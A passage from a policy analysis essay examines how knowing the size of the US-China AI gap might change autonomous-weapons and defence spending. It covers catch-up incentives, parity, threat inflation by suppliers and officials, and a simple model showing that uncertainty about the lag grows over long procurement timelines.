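The easier response is to compete in other areas. China could buy more drones that need little AI, because it has the factories and parts to make them. It could spend more on jamming, which works against drones that rely on a radio link, however capable their AI is. It could also build more nuclear missiles, as the Soviet Union did after learning that Washington knew the Soviets were behind. Some of these choices would reduce spending on autonomous weapons, but none would obviously reduce total military spending.

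The state that is behind might instead try to catch up. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to match and then surpass the American armed forces. For anyone who holds that view, proof of a lag is a reason to spend more on AI. The money might come from weapons purchases at first, but if the effort succeeded, there would be better weapons to buy later.

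The size of the gap affects which response is likely. If China knew it was six months behind, it could reasonably hope to catch up. A gap of several years might discourage it from trying, but would also be more frightening, especially if Chinese leaders thought that AI could threaten their nuclear forces. It is therefore hard to find a gap that would discourage China from competing without also alarming it.

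### If both know they are level

Known parity would remove the fear that the other side was secretly far ahead. If each government had been spending more on autonomous weapons to guard against that possibility, both could cut the extra spending. Parity is also a natural starting point for an agreement, because neither side would have to accept a lower limit than the other.

However, neither state could count on better AI to win, so each would have a stronger reason to look for an advantage in numbers or small technical improvements, as in the contest model. Anthropic's warning about close races also applies here, although it is about safety rather than military budgets.

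Which effect is stronger depends on what each government believed before. The US government currently believes that it leads, so news of parity would be unwelcome. In November, the House committees reacted to GLM-5.3 by treating a narrower gap in hacking as a reason for alarm, which suggests how Washington might respond. The same news would reassure the Chinese government, and its army might then spend less on making up for poor software. One confirmed estimate could therefore raise American spending and lower Chinese spending.

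Parity would help most as part of a bargain. Two governments that knew they were level could agree to limit particular weapons, such as swarms above a certain size, each knowing that it was not giving up a lead. The shared estimate would save money only by making these limits easier to accept.

### Who gains from an alarming estimate

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. It could prevent savings even if good information existed, because agencies and companies that gain from military spending help interpret that information.

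Hegseth has given some of those companies a formal role in Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies that the American military will need in future wars. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which sells autonomous drones, will help to direct it. A project led by suppliers is unlikely to conclude that the Pentagon should buy less. This does not show that either man will exaggerate a threat, and people who build weapons may well understand them best.

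Officials can have similar incentives. An office that hopes to increase its budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion has little reason to publicise evidence that the danger is small. During the Cold War, the Air Force saw the same photographs as other agencies but counted more Soviet missiles.

Officials can exaggerate China's strength or weakness in AI by choosing which measure to cite. An official who wants more money can cite the ranking on which Chinese models are nearly level, and one who wants to defend current policy can cite the test on which they are eight months behind. Agreed tests would make this harder, but an official who wants more money could still talk about factories instead of models, since China has a real advantage there.

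Some arguments also support the same policy whether the gap is large or small. Anthropic presents the American lead in compute as an opportunity the United States must not waste, and the narrow gap between models as a reason for urgency. Both could be correct, but if a large gap and a small gap are both reasons for tighter controls, measuring the gap more accurately will not change the advice.

The size of the request may not be based on an estimate of any threat. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, told the New York Times that the $1.5 trillion total had no "grounding in actual military need", as Rosenberg and Rainey report. If she is right, intelligence about China cannot lower it much. Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the $1.15 trillion in the regular part of the request. On that view,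 politics will limit the budget more than intelligence will.

### Budgets last longer than leads

The Pentagon presented its request on 21 April 2026, and government funding was due to lapse on 11 December with no full-year defence budget in place. The two dates are almost eight months apart, about as long as the lead that CAISI measured in the spring. By December, newer models had replaced every model that an April estimate could have used.

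Spending the money takes even longer. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law in July 2025, the government had committed only half of the law's defence money. DAWG would have until about 2031 to use its share of the new package. Turning money into a working weapon can then take from less than a year to seven years. Anthropic's "weeks, not years" is plausible for a software update or a hacking tool, but not for a new aircraft.

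A planner therefore needs to know who will lead when the weapon is ready. Suppose today's estimate of China's lag has an error of e months, and the lag drifts at random by about d months a year. The uncertainty about the lag after t years is then

√(e² + d²t)

If e and d are both 3, removing all the error from today's estimate has the following effect:

| Time until the weapon is ready | Uncertainty with today's estimate | Uncertainty if today's lag were known exactly | Reduction |
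|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.7 months | 2.1 months | 42% |
| 2 years | 5.2 months | 4.2 months | 18% |
| 5 years | 7.3 months | 6.7 months | 9% |

Knowing exactly how far China lags today would help a great deal with decisions about software, but very little with decisions about factories or aircraft. Even if China were known to be exactly eight months behind, it would have about a 12 percent chance of being ahead in five years. This estimate assumes that the lag drifts over time, but the assumed drift is modest given that Epoch AI's figures for the lag have ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023.

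A much larger American lead of 24 months, with the same drift, would leave China almost no chance of being ahead five years later. This is the strongest argument that Anthropic's policy could eventually lower American spending. However, it assumes that China would not try much harder to catch up, and a lead of that size might provoke China to do so.

Governments could also make their budgets easier to change. If the Pentagon kept part of DAWG's money in reserve, it could wait for newer estimates before deciding what to buy. The flexible funds Hurst prefers would allow this. Senate appropriators want steadier annual funding because companies will not build factories without predictable orders, but the appropriators also warn that long contracts make it harder to adapt. A ministry that commits to several years of production gets more weapons for its money, but if it later learns that it does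 not need them, it has lost most of the potential savings.
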